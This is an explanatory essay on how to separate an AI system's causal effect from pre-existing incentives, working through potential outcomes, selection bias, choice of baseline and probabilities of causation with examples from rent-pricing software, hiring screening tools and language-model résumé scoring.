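# Separating an AI system's causal effect from the incentives it merely reflects

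## What it means to say an AI system caused an outcome

Causal attribution, applied to AI, means finding out how much of an outcome a system produced and how much would have happened without it. This is hard because companies deploy these systems where people already have strong motives. Landlords, for example, wanted higher rents before any software recommended them. The system's causal effect is the difference between the outcome with the system and the outcome for the same people or market without it. An auditor tries to separate this effect from the influence of incentives that exist apart from the system, such as profit, user demand or the price of an advertisement.

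One of three current disputes that depend on this distinction involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. Renters accuse it of helping landlords collude to raise rents, and a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million, as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. RealPage blames higher rents on a persistent shortage of rental housing, rising demand and higher costs. In *The Arguments Against RealPage Aren't Real*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, also points to property owners who seek short-term profit.

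A job applicant accuses the personnel-software company Workday of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Another possible explanation is that the employers already preferred other people. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer turns on and configures the screening features (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

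Critics also accuse social media feeds of polarising voters, one of several worries that Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) review in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. The rival explanation is the users' own taste. Akpinar, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, imagine an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. That user's feed is narrow because of the user's taste, and a partisan feed could have the same explanation.

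The rival explanations are plausible, since landlords do want profit and housing is short in many cities. But neither the landlords' motive nor their use of the software shows what caused the outcome unless we know what would have happened without the software.

### Two potential outcomes, of which one is ever observed

Statisticians define a system's causal effect using two quantities for each unit the system acts on, such as a flat, an applicant, a voter or a whole city. Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the system, and Y(0) is the outcome the same unit would have without the system. These are the unit's potential outcomes, and the causal effect on the unit is the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to non-experimental data in 1974, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) recount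 in *Causal Inference*.

Suppose a landlord follows the software's recommendation and lets a flat for $1,840 a month, but would have asked $1,800 for the same flat in the same month without it. Then Y(1) is $1,840, Y(0) is $1,800 and the software's effect on that flat's rent is $40 a month. Nobody can observe both rents, because the landlord either used the software that month or did not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The outcome that did not occur, here the $1,800 rent, is the counterfactual. More data will not supply it because, as Cunningham explains in *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, half of the potential outcomes never existed.

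Holland describes two ways round the problem, and both require an assumption that no one can fully test. The first is to assume that a unit behaves the same way each time, as most people do when they turn a light on and off and attribute the difference to the switch. This assumption suits software fairly well, and an auditor with access to a screening model can run the same CV through it twice with one detail changed. But that measures the detail's effect on the model's score, not on who gets the job, which also depends on a recruiter who may or may not look at the score. The second is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one, using some units to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0). Most of the evidence on deployed systems comes from this second approach.

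The definition has two conditions. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to another cause, so "without the system" has to name an alternative, such as a human recruiter or a chronological feed, and a different alternative can give a different answer. Wang and colleagues add that the usual notation assumes no interference, meaning that one unit's outcome does not depend on whether other units got the treatment. They give vaccines as an example where this assumption fails, because my neighbour's vaccination also protects me. It probably also fails for competing landlords in one city.

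### Why users and non-users differ before the system arrives

Comparing those who use a system with those who do not can give a misleading estimate of its average effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. In an invented city, large and small landlords own equal numbers of flats, and every large landlord but no small one has adopted pricing software.

| Owner of the flat | Average rent with software, Y(1) | Average rent without software, Y(0) | Effect |
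|---|---|---|---|
| Large landlords (all users) | $1,840 (observed) | $1,800 (never observed) | $40 |
| Small landlords (no users) | $1,520 (never observed) | $1,500 (observed) | $20 |

An auditor can observe only two of these rents, $1,840 and $1,500. The gap between them is $340 a month, but the software adds only $40 to the rent of flats where landlords use it. The other $300 is how much more large landlords would charge than small ones without the software, because large landlords own newer buildings in more expensive districts. This $300 is selection bias, the error that arises because users of a system differed from non-users before they used it.

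The split holds for any numbers. Write E[ ] for an average and a vertical bar for "among". Then

E[Y | users] − E[Y | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + { E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] }

The left side is the raw gap. The first term on the right is the effect on users, and the term in braces is the selection bias. On the left side, users show their Y(1) and non-users their Y(0), so subtracting and adding back the rent users would have charged without the system gives the right side. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the same identity, with the warning that the bias can be arbitrarily large without random assignment.

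Selection bias can also have the opposite sign to the causal effect and outweigh it. Cunningham gives an invented example of ten Covid patients whose doctor knows exactly whom a ventilator will help, and she ventilates only those five. They gain 4.4 years of life on average, but they were so ill that they would have lived only 2.6 years otherwise, against 7.4 for the rest. The raw gap is 4.4 + (2.6 − 7.4), or −0.4 years, so the ventilators appear to shorten lives. Similarly, a firm that buys screening software because it gets too many applications was already rejecting most of them, so its high rejection rate afterwards is weak evidence that the software increased rejections.

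In the invented city, landlord size is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who uses the system and the outcome, which makes a raw comparison misleading. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training scheme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. Another change that happens at the same time can also be a confounder. Courts in several American states use risk-assessment tools to help judges decide whom to hold before trial, and pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state adopted one. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that such tools often arrive together with broader reform of prosecution, which makes it hard to tell how much of any fall the tool caused.

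The standard remedy is to compare large landlords who use the software with large landlords who do not. This is impossible in the invented city, where every large landlord adopted it. In a real city a few would have held out, and the auditor would have to ask why. If the owners most determined to raise revenue are the ones who buy the software, and they would have raised rents the most without it, then their determination is a confounder too. Rent rolls don't record it, so the auditor could mistake its effect on rents for the software's.

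People's choices can also hide a real effect. Cunningham describes a sailor who moves her rudder to cancel every gust, so the boat goes straight and an onlooker concludes the rudder does nothing. Similarly, a landlord who switched on pricing software just as the local market weakened might see flat rents before and after, even though rents would have dropped without the software.

Randomisation removes the problem because landlords no longer choose whether to use the software. If a court tossed a coin for every flat in the city and assigned the software to those that came up heads, then with enough flats, each group would be about half large landlords' flats and half small landlords'. The flats with software would average $1,680 and those without $1,650. The $30 gap is the average of the $40 and $20 effects in the table, and the $300 disappears. The coin toss is unrelated to what a flat would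 have fetched without the software, so the two groups have the same average Y(0) and the term in braces is zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* stresses that this is a much stronger guarantee than similarity on recorded characteristics. The coin also balances the owners' determination, which nobody measured.

The $30 is the average effect over all flats, but renters who sue are asking about flats whose landlords chose the software, where the effect is $40. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to treating randomised trials as true by construction, because a trial still fails if people drop out of the two groups at different rates or if the groups influence each other. Landlords and employers also rarely agree to random assignment, so much of an auditor's work is finding situations where something close to chance decided who got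 the system.

### Three meanings of "it only reflects incentives"

When a company replies that its system merely reflects incentives, it may mean any of three things, each with different consequences. The single flat in the earlier example now rents for $1,840, up from $1,800 last year, and the landlord had wanted more money all along.

- *It would have happened anyway.* The landlord would have asked $1,840 with or without the software. The effect is zero.
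- *The system is the channel.* The landlord wanted more but had no idea the market would bear it, and would have stayed at $1,800. The software showed the way. The effect is $40.
- *The system amplifies the incentive.* The landlord would have gone to $1,820 unaided and went to $1,840 with the software. The effect is $20.

In all of these cases, the landlord's motive is real, the software is in use and the rent is $1,840. Someone who looked only at the landlord's books and character could not tell them apart. The cases differ only in Y(0), the rent the landlord would have charged without the software. The software had no effect on the rent only if Y(0) is also $1,840.

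The claim that an outcome would have happened without the AI system is a strong one and needs its own evidence. In Holland's formal terms, the causal effect is zero if an event occurs both with the cause and without it. Cunningham gives the example of a neighbour's rooster that crowed before every sunrise until a cat killed it, after which the sun still rose. A defendant who makes this claim has to produce similar evidence, a comparable case in which the system was absent and the outcome still occurred.

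It also matters whether a causal claim is about a total or a particular person. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and both the software and the recruiter it replaced would reject 50 of them. The software's average effect on rejection is zero, but it may reject the same 50 people as the recruiter or the other 50. An experiment in which only one of the two assesses each applicant cannot show which. Wang and colleagues explain that what would have happened to a given individual, in light of what did happen, depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) are related within the same person, which randomised data do not reveal. They give the example of a $10,000 prize for guessing a coin toss. Guessing heads is as good as guessing tails on average, but a player who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. Similarly, showing that employers would have rejected as many people without the software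 does not refute a particular applicant's claim that they would have hired him.

The channel defence doesn't deny causation, though it often sounds as if it does. Workday's statement that it made none of the decisions is about who decided. The employer might still have decided differently without the software, for instance because a low match score meant that nobody opened the file. RealPage says that its customers may reject its recommendations, but whether they do is an empirical matter. Liu and colleagues cite a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions about which employment programme suited a jobseeker. A recommendation has no effect through people's decisions if everybody ignores it, and a large effect if most people follow it. When people do follow it, the motive and the system are both causes, since the rent would have stayed at $1,800 if either had been missing.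 It therefore makes no sense to divide the effect between them in percentages that add up to a hundred.

However, a channel may be replaceable. RealPage told ProPublica that landlords who set rents by hand typically phone competitors to ask about theirs. If those calls would also have led to $1,840, then the software carried the incentive but didn't change the rent, and the case belongs under "would have happened anyway". RealPage was arguing that manual pricing carries its own risk of collusion. Using its point as a causal argument would require evidence of what rents the calls would have produced.

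Some incentives are part of the system. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a platform shapes what people see partly by rewarding creators, and that if it stopped paying for some type of content, creators would probably make less of it. A platform that attributes angry videos to creators chasing views is pointing to an incentive it created. When auditors estimate what would have happened without the system, they should therefore remove the payment rule too.

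Amplification is probably the most common case in practice and the hardest to argue about, because both sides are partly right. The landlord in the example is right that rents were going up, and the tenant is right that the software made the rise twice as large. A further difficulty is that a system can change people's preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a loop on YouTube in which the recommender infers what a user likes, repeated exposure changes those tastes, and the recommender then learns from the changed tastes. After some years of this, a close match between a user's feed and their present preferences is poor evidence that the feed only reflected them, since it partly produced them.

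## Choosing what the system is compared with

A system's effect is defined only relative to an alternative, and a different alternative can change its size or even reverse its sign. In an invented example, an employer's screening software invites 30% of applicants from group A to interview and 20% of applicants from group B, a gap of 10 points. Recruiters reading the same CVs would have invited 30% and 24%, a gap of 6 points. The software accounts for 4 of the 10 points when compared with the recruiters, and all 10 when compared with inviting both groups at the same rate.

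The alternative that an auditor chooses is the comparison condition, and this employer has several to choose from. All the figures are invented.

| Comparison condition | Group A invited | Group B invited | Gap | Points the current software adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 30% | 24% | 6 | 4 |
| The previous software | 30% | 18% | 12 | −2 |
| A simple rule (three years' experience) | 30% | 21% | 9 | 1 |
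| The same software, trained to predict job performance instead of recruiters' past choices | 30% | 27% | 3 | 7 |
| Equal selection | 30% | 30% | 0 | 10 |

The vendor can truthfully say its product narrowed the gap by 2 points, while a rejected applicant's lawyer can truthfully say it widened the gap by 4.

The table doesn't include "no system" as a comparison because somebody still has to decide whom to interview. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is usually to apply manual rules or leave the decision to staff. These alternatives also reflect value judgments. The priority rules for American housing vouchers, for example, mix health needs with local ties and old ideas about who deserves help.

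The effect of removing a system also depends on how it is removed. Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the number of deaths prevented by eliminating obesity depends on whether people lose weight by eating differently or by liposuction. Likewise, if a court banned the screening software tomorrow, the employer's recruiters might face 5,000 applications with no extra hours, and under that pressure they might not invite 24% of group B. The effect can also depend on the starting point. On the social network X, switching the feed algorithm on and switching it off did not have equal and opposite effects.

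The auditor also has to specify the intervention, the outcome and the metric, as Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. An auditor can change what a recommender shows to measure its effect on users' ratings, or change a user's own ratings to measure how much control that user has over the recommendations. In the hiring case, the metric could be the ratio of the two selection rates instead of the gap. The ratio is 24/30, or exactly four fifths, for the recruiters and 20/30, or two thirds, for the software. American employment practice treats a ratio below four fifths as adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant, so the software puts this employer below the threshold that its recruiters would have just met.

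### Why the shares add up to more than the whole

Once the alternative is settled, it is tempting to ask what share of an outcome belongs to the system and what share to the incentive. Suppose that a flat's monthly rent exceeds the competitive level by these invented markups:

| | No pricing software | Pricing software |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to raise rents | $0 | $0 |
| Incentive to raise rents | $10 | $35 |

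The landlord without the incentive might be a charity that rents out flats at cost and would keep doing so whatever the software recommended. A landlord who wants more money raises the rent by $10 without the software and by $35 with it.

Removing the software saves the tenant $25, and removing the incentive saves $35. The savings add up to $60 on a $35 markup because $25 of the markup depends on both causes and is counted twice. The same problem arises in epidemiology. Levine notes that a heart attack in someone with high blood pressure and high cholesterol may be attributed to either, so fractions calculated one factor at a time usually add up to more than 100%. She cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that attempts to divide causation among joint causes are meaningless for understanding how those causes work.

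Some methods do produce shares that sum to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* divides cases of a disease among background causes, each exposure alone and the interaction of the two. Applied to the rent table, the same arithmetic gives $0 to background, $10 to the incentive alone, $0 to the software alone and 35 − 10 − 0 + 0 = $25 to the interaction. This is a fair description, but it doesn't settle how to divide the $25 between the incentive and the software. The software's share is $25 if it is added after the incentive and $0 if it is added first. Splitting the $25 equally is a convention that no rent data could show to be correct.

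The landlord's lawyer can therefore say correctly that the incentive explains the entire markup, but this doesn't reduce the software's effect. The two savings differ in practical use. Levine's test for any such figure is whether someone can name an intervention that would bring it about. A court can order landlords to stop using the software, so the $25 is a forecast of something that could happen. No similar order could produce the saving from removing the incentive, because nobody can order landlords to stop wanting money.

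She also warns that defining the exposure broadly inflates the share of cases attributed to it. If being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, it would account for practically every case. An auditor who counted every spreadsheet as "pricing software" would get a similarly large and useless number.

### When the system is a channel

The table varies the incentive and the software independently, but landlords who want more money are the ones who buy the software. The incentive then raises rents both directly and through the software. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives definitions for this situation. The total effect of the incentive is $35, the difference in rent between a landlord who has the incentive, and so buys the software, and one who has neither. The natural direct effect is $10, the increase in rent when the landlord has the incentive but the software stays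 as it would have been without it, which here means switched off.

Pearl measures the indirect effect by withholding the original cause and supplying only what it would have set in motion. Here, a landlord with no incentive to raise rents receives the software anyway, and the markup is $0. The direct effect of $10 and the indirect effect of $0 then fall $25 short of the $35 total. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) uses an indirect effect that keeps the incentive in place while the software changes. That gives 35 − 10 = $25, and the two parts sum to $35. The software's contribution as a channel is therefore either nothing or most of the markup, depending on the definition. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of a book by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, lists four components of a total effect, which analysts can combine into several different "direct"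 and "indirect" totals.

An auditor of the software rarely needs this decomposition. The auditor can estimate the $25 by randomly assigning the software among landlords who already want higher rents, without assuming anything about where their motives came from. Natural direct and indirect effects are much harder to estimate because, as Pearl explains, they depend on what the same unit would do both with and without the original cause.

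The direct effect at issue in discrimination cases is different from the effect of replacing recruiters with software. Pearl quotes a 1996 American ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race and everything else been the same. This is the direct effect of race on the decision. If the invented employer's software scored only years of experience, of which group B has fewer on average, the direct effect of group membership would be zero, and an auditor who changed only the name on a CV would find no difference. The software would still add 4 points to the gap that recruiters would have left.

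### Landlords who would have telephoned anyway

A harder case arises if the phone calls that RealPage says landlords make when they price by hand would have produced the same $35 markup. The software then had no effect on rents, even though the landlords used it to set them.

Under the usual test, which lawyers call "but for", the software caused the higher rents if they would have been lower without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, shows how this test fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but almost everyone would say that she broke it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a legal version in which one fire burns down a house just before a second fire reaches it.

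Their solution is to apply the but-for test while holding certain other facts fixed. In Halpern's revised version, an analyst may hold fixed only facts that were actually true. In the landlords' case, nobody telephoned. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the software, the landlords don't coordinate and there is no $35 markup, so the software is an actual cause of the rents. The telephone is not a cause, because no calls took place.

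The verdict changes if the landlords used the software and also telephoned, and either would have been enough. Statisticians and philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match. Under the earlier definition, each is a cause, because the analyst may suppose that the other was absent. The revised definition does not allow that step, so the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause under every version of the definition.

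Halpern does not believe anyone can prove one definition of causation right, and he and Pearl stress that whether something counts as a cause depends on which events an analyst includes in the model. A landlord's expert might include only whether rents rose, while a tenant's expert might also include how the landlords set them. Halpern and Pearl think the two sides should argue over which model better represents the world.

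An auditor should therefore report separately that the software brought about the rents these tenants paid and that banning it would save them nothing if the landlords went back to the telephone. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that backup causes shrink a measured effect even in a study free of confounding and can make a true cause look harmless. A finding of zero may mean that the software did nothing, or that it led to the same rents landlords would otherwise have set by telephone. Records of how landlords set each rent would help an auditor tell which.

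The telephone may also have been a poor substitute for the software, since several hundred owners repricing thousands of flats every day probably cannot compare rents by phone the way two owners can. If phone calls would have had the same result three months later, the software's effect is three months of higher rent.

### The probability that a harm needed the system

Someone whom a system has harmed usually wants to know whether it would have happened anyway. Two computer scientists, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the harm did occur. If Y is 1 for a harm and 0 for none, then

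PN = P( Y(0) = 0 | the person faced the system and Y = 1 )

Suppose an employer randomly assigns qualified applicants to software or to recruiters. The software rejects 20% of its applicants (P1), and the recruiters reject 12% of theirs (P0). Because the assignment is random, the recruiters would have rejected about 12 of every 100 applicants the software assessed, but nobody knows which 12. If all 12 are among the 20 the software rejected, the other 8 were rejected because of the software, and PN is 8/20, or 40%. If none of them are, the recruiters would have passed all 20, and PN is 100%.

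The lower bound is (P1 − P0)/P1, and it holds only without confounding, which random assignment rules out. To get exactly 40% instead of a range, the auditor must also assume monotonicity, meaning that the software never accepts anyone whom the recruiters would have rejected. This is hard to believe about hiring, because software and recruiters make different mistakes, though the equivalent assumption is often reasonable for a poison, which seldom saves lives. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) obtains exact values from monotonicity or from an alternative independence assumption, and notes that both may fail in practice. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of narrowing the range using whatever the analyst knows about the causal structure.

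The lower bound also depends on what the system is compared with. If the alternative were older software that rejected 18%, it would fall from 40% to 10%.

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required the risk with the cause to be more than double the risk without it, since the lower bound then passes 50%, or "more probable than not". Here the ratio is 20/12, or 1.67, and the lower bound is 40%. Because 40% is a minimum, it doesn't show that the software probably wasn't responsible. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision involving smoking and lung cancer, explains that when the ratio is below 2, group data alone cannot settle whether causation is more likely than not.

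The range also cannot show whether a particular applicant would have got past a recruiter, because it describes the 20 rejected applicants as a group. A recruiter would still have rejected someone who lacked a licence that recruiters always insist on, even if the group's figure were 90%.

A further complication arises when people choose a system themselves. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who had chosen to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, so the trial alone gives a lower bound of 2/16, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients chose the drug. Of every 1,000 who took it, 2 died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoided it.

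According to the trial, 28 in every 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. There were already 28 deaths among the 1,000 who avoided it, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both of the users who died, and the probability of necessity for Mr A is 100%. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers. Combining a trial with records of ordinary use would also suit pricing software, because the records can supply what a trial across all landlords leaves out.

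### The realistic alternative or a fair standard

The auditor of the invented employer still has to decide whether to report 4 points or 10. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, because the correct answers needed to judge either one in absolute terms are often costly, late or impossible to obtain. An employer, for example, never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job. The comparison also matches the employer's real choice and keeps an auditor from blaming the software for a gap that the recruiters would have left too.

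The objection is that the existing process may itself be unfair, and measuring from it leaves out the recruiters' 6 points. The baseline can also rise with each replacement. If the recruiters leave a gap of 6 points, the first software 8 and its replacement 10, each product adds only 2 points to the gap left by the process it replaced.

Developers of large language models face the same difficulty when they assess "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds relative to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether they measure from a world without modern AI or from one that already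 contains the riskiest models available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs unnoticed as baselines shift. An auditor can guard against this by keeping the baseline at a fixed date, which for the employer means continuing to measure against the recruiters.

The argument for comparing a system with a fair standard is that an employer's bad treatment of earlier applicants doesn't weaken a new applicant's claim to fair treatment. Much technical work on fairness takes this view and measures how far a system's decisions depart from parity between groups. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object that parity misses some injustices, since a judge who denied parole to every defendant would satisfy it. They add that measuring the distance from an ideal doesn't identify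 what caused the gap or who ought to close it, and that acting on this measurement alone can make matters worse. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they would start from people's actual complaints, look for the mechanism behind them and ask who is responsible for changing it.

The objection about causes seems decisive for attribution, because equal selection is an outcome and no employer could have run it in place of the software. Saying that the software accounts for all 10 points means that its results are 10 points from the standard, and by the same reasoning the recruiters would account for all 6 of theirs. The claim becomes causal only when someone names a procedure that would produce equal rates, such as a lower cut-off score for group B.

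The choice of comparison still matters for responsibility. The employer decides whom to interview, whatever tool it uses, so it is answerable for the full 10-point gap. The vendor can fairly say that 6 of those points would have been there without its product. It would find it harder to explain why it did not train the tool to predict job performance, which would have left a gap of only 3 points. Comparing the tool with that version, rather than with the employer's past practice or an ideal that no one has met, shows that a different design choice would have avoided 7 of the 10 points.

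Because so many alternatives are defensible, an auditor should name the comparison condition before seeing any results. Otherwise each side can wait for the results and choose the alternative that suits it.

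## Hiring software: replaying the model and comparing it with recruiters

An auditor who has chosen a comparison condition for hiring software can collect two kinds of evidence. With access to the model, the auditor can replay it by feeding it stored applications again or by changing one detail of an application to see whether the score changes. Replaying shows how the model scores applications, but measuring its effect on hiring requires a comparison with recruiters, ideally by randomly assigning applicants to the software or to recruiters. Both tests include only people who have already applied, so they miss the influence of the platforms that decide who sees a job advertisement.

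### Replaying four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants pass. The others have little chance, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications and no hiring manager can read them all.

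To test for adverse impact, Bommasani and colleagues calculated two numbers for each racial group. Write s for the share of a group that the model recommends, n for the number of applicants in the group, and "top" for the group with the highest share. Then

impact ratio = s(group) / s(top)

z = [ s(top) − s(group) ] / √( p(1 − p) × [ 1/n(top) + 1/n(group) ] )

where p is the share recommended in the two groups combined. The four-fifths threshold applies to the ratio, and the gap counts as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, which means that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

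Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the adverse impact test, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported the same result. But American guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test (10.62%). Those positions received 25.87% of all the applications that Black people submitted. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. These figures are corrected for running hundreds of tests at once. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6% of positions.

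Pooling hides the problem because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Its average looks fair, but that does not help applicants for the finance jobs. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools nevertheless appears to merge data from different employers. The study probably undercounts failing positions, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis excluded positions with too few who did.

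### Rejection from every job

In the same records, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none. The figure would be about 3% if every position rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, also more than independent rejections would produce. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection and attribute it to employers' reliance on one vendor. An applicant can take the games only once every 330 days, so every employer in that time receives the same results. Twelve of the games are common to all positions, and 42 of the models served more than one employer.

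Another possible cause is that some people are weaker candidates for almost any job, in which case separate recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. They point instead to an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and in which rejection from every job was no more common than chance predicts. This comparison is weak because Kline and his co-authors wrote the résumés to be about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for the firms to reject repeatedly.

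A replay can show what a model would have done with someone who never applied, which a study of recruiters cannot. This is possible because the models are deterministic, so the same games produce the same score every time. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through its models. They got results for 939 people on 495 models, or about 465,000 decisions, nearly all for applications that nobody had made. Every person passed at least 52 models, so people whom pymetrics had rejected everywhere they applied could have passed somewhere else.

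Few people can apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the models that person had actually faced. With that limit, a person had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

This doesn't mean that the shared vendor leaves more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. When three candidates compete for two jobs, one goes without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The simulation has no such limit because each model passes anyone above 0.5, however many others have passed. Sharing a vendor can still change who goes without, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm with an extreme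 bias against one group would shut out everyone in that group.

The study also has no human baseline. Nobody knows whom recruiters would have picked from the same 4.2 million applications, so it cannot show whether pymetrics widened or narrowed the gaps between groups, although the researchers write in their summary for Stanford HAI that these tools "increase racial bias". They estimate that equal selection in the failing positions would have led to about 11,500 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,300 more for Asian applicants. Those figures compare pymetrics with equal selection, and recruiters might have recommended more or fewer of these applicants than pymetrics did. With 2,400 applications per position, the realistic alternative may be a keyword filter, or a recruiter who stops after the first hundred, rather than one who reads them all.

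### How a model learns from the people already hired

Training on current employees can carry a firm's old preferences into its new software, even if the model never receives anyone's race. In a hypothetical firm, groups A and B apply in equal numbers, and for years recruiters have passed 60% of group A and 30% of group B. So 40 of the 60 people now in the job are from group A and 20 are from group B. One of the vendor's games records whether a player is fast or slow. Speed is irrelevant to the job, and the recruiters didn't know how fast anyone played, but 60% of group A play fast and 40% of group B do.

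Among the 60 employees, 32 play fast: 24 from group A and 8 from group B. Among 60 random people, half from each group, 30 play fast: 18 from group A and 12 from group B. Fast players are slightly more common among employees, so a model trained to tell employees from random people gives fast players a score of 32/62, or 0.52, and slow players 28/58, or 0.48. With the cut-off at 0.5, it recommends every fast player and no slow one, which means 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

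The impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. With 500 applicants from each group, z is 6.3, so the model clearly fails the adverse-impact test. But the recruiters' ratio was 30/60, or 0.5. Replacing the recruiters with the model would shrink the gap from 30 points to 20 and pass 50 more of the 500 applicants from group B. A regulator would be right to investigate the model, even though the vendor could correctly reply that it treats group B better than the recruiters did.

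The recruiters' preference still caused the model's gap. If they had passed both groups at the same rate, the firm would employ 30 people from each, 30 of the 60 would play fast, and the model would have learned nothing from speed. Here the model reproduced only the part of their preference that showed up in the game. But the cut-off turned a difference of two employees into a rule that separated every fast player from every slow one, so in a firm whose recruiters had only slightly favoured group A, the same rule would have amplified their preference.

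The number of applicants also matters. With 15 people from each group instead of 500, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be 1.1 and the model would pass the significance test. A small employer can therefore use a model with a large gap for a long time before a test detects it.

Vendors know about this risk. Pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before release, and outside researchers whom it funded found that it had done so during training for the seven models they inspected. The failures that Bommasani and colleagues found occurred later, among real applicants. One possible reason is that applicants differ from the people on whom the vendor checked the model. Another problem is that the training data record who works at the firm, not who works well there, so people whom earlier recruiters rejected could not become positive examples.

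### Changing the name on a résumé

Pymetrics scores how applicants play games, so there is no name to alter. Language models that read résumés can be tested more directly. An, Huang, Lin and Tai created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly chosen work experience, education and skills, and gave them names that signal a gender and a race. They had five language models score each résumé from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). Because they assigned the qualifications at random, any difference in average scores comes from the names.

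For one of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the differences from White men were small:

| Name signals | Score difference from White men | Change in chance of passing an 80-point cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White woman | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black man | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

About 35% of the résumés reached 80 points. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave women higher scores, and most scored Black men below White men. These models are now several generations old, so the gaps may differ in size in the models that employers use today.

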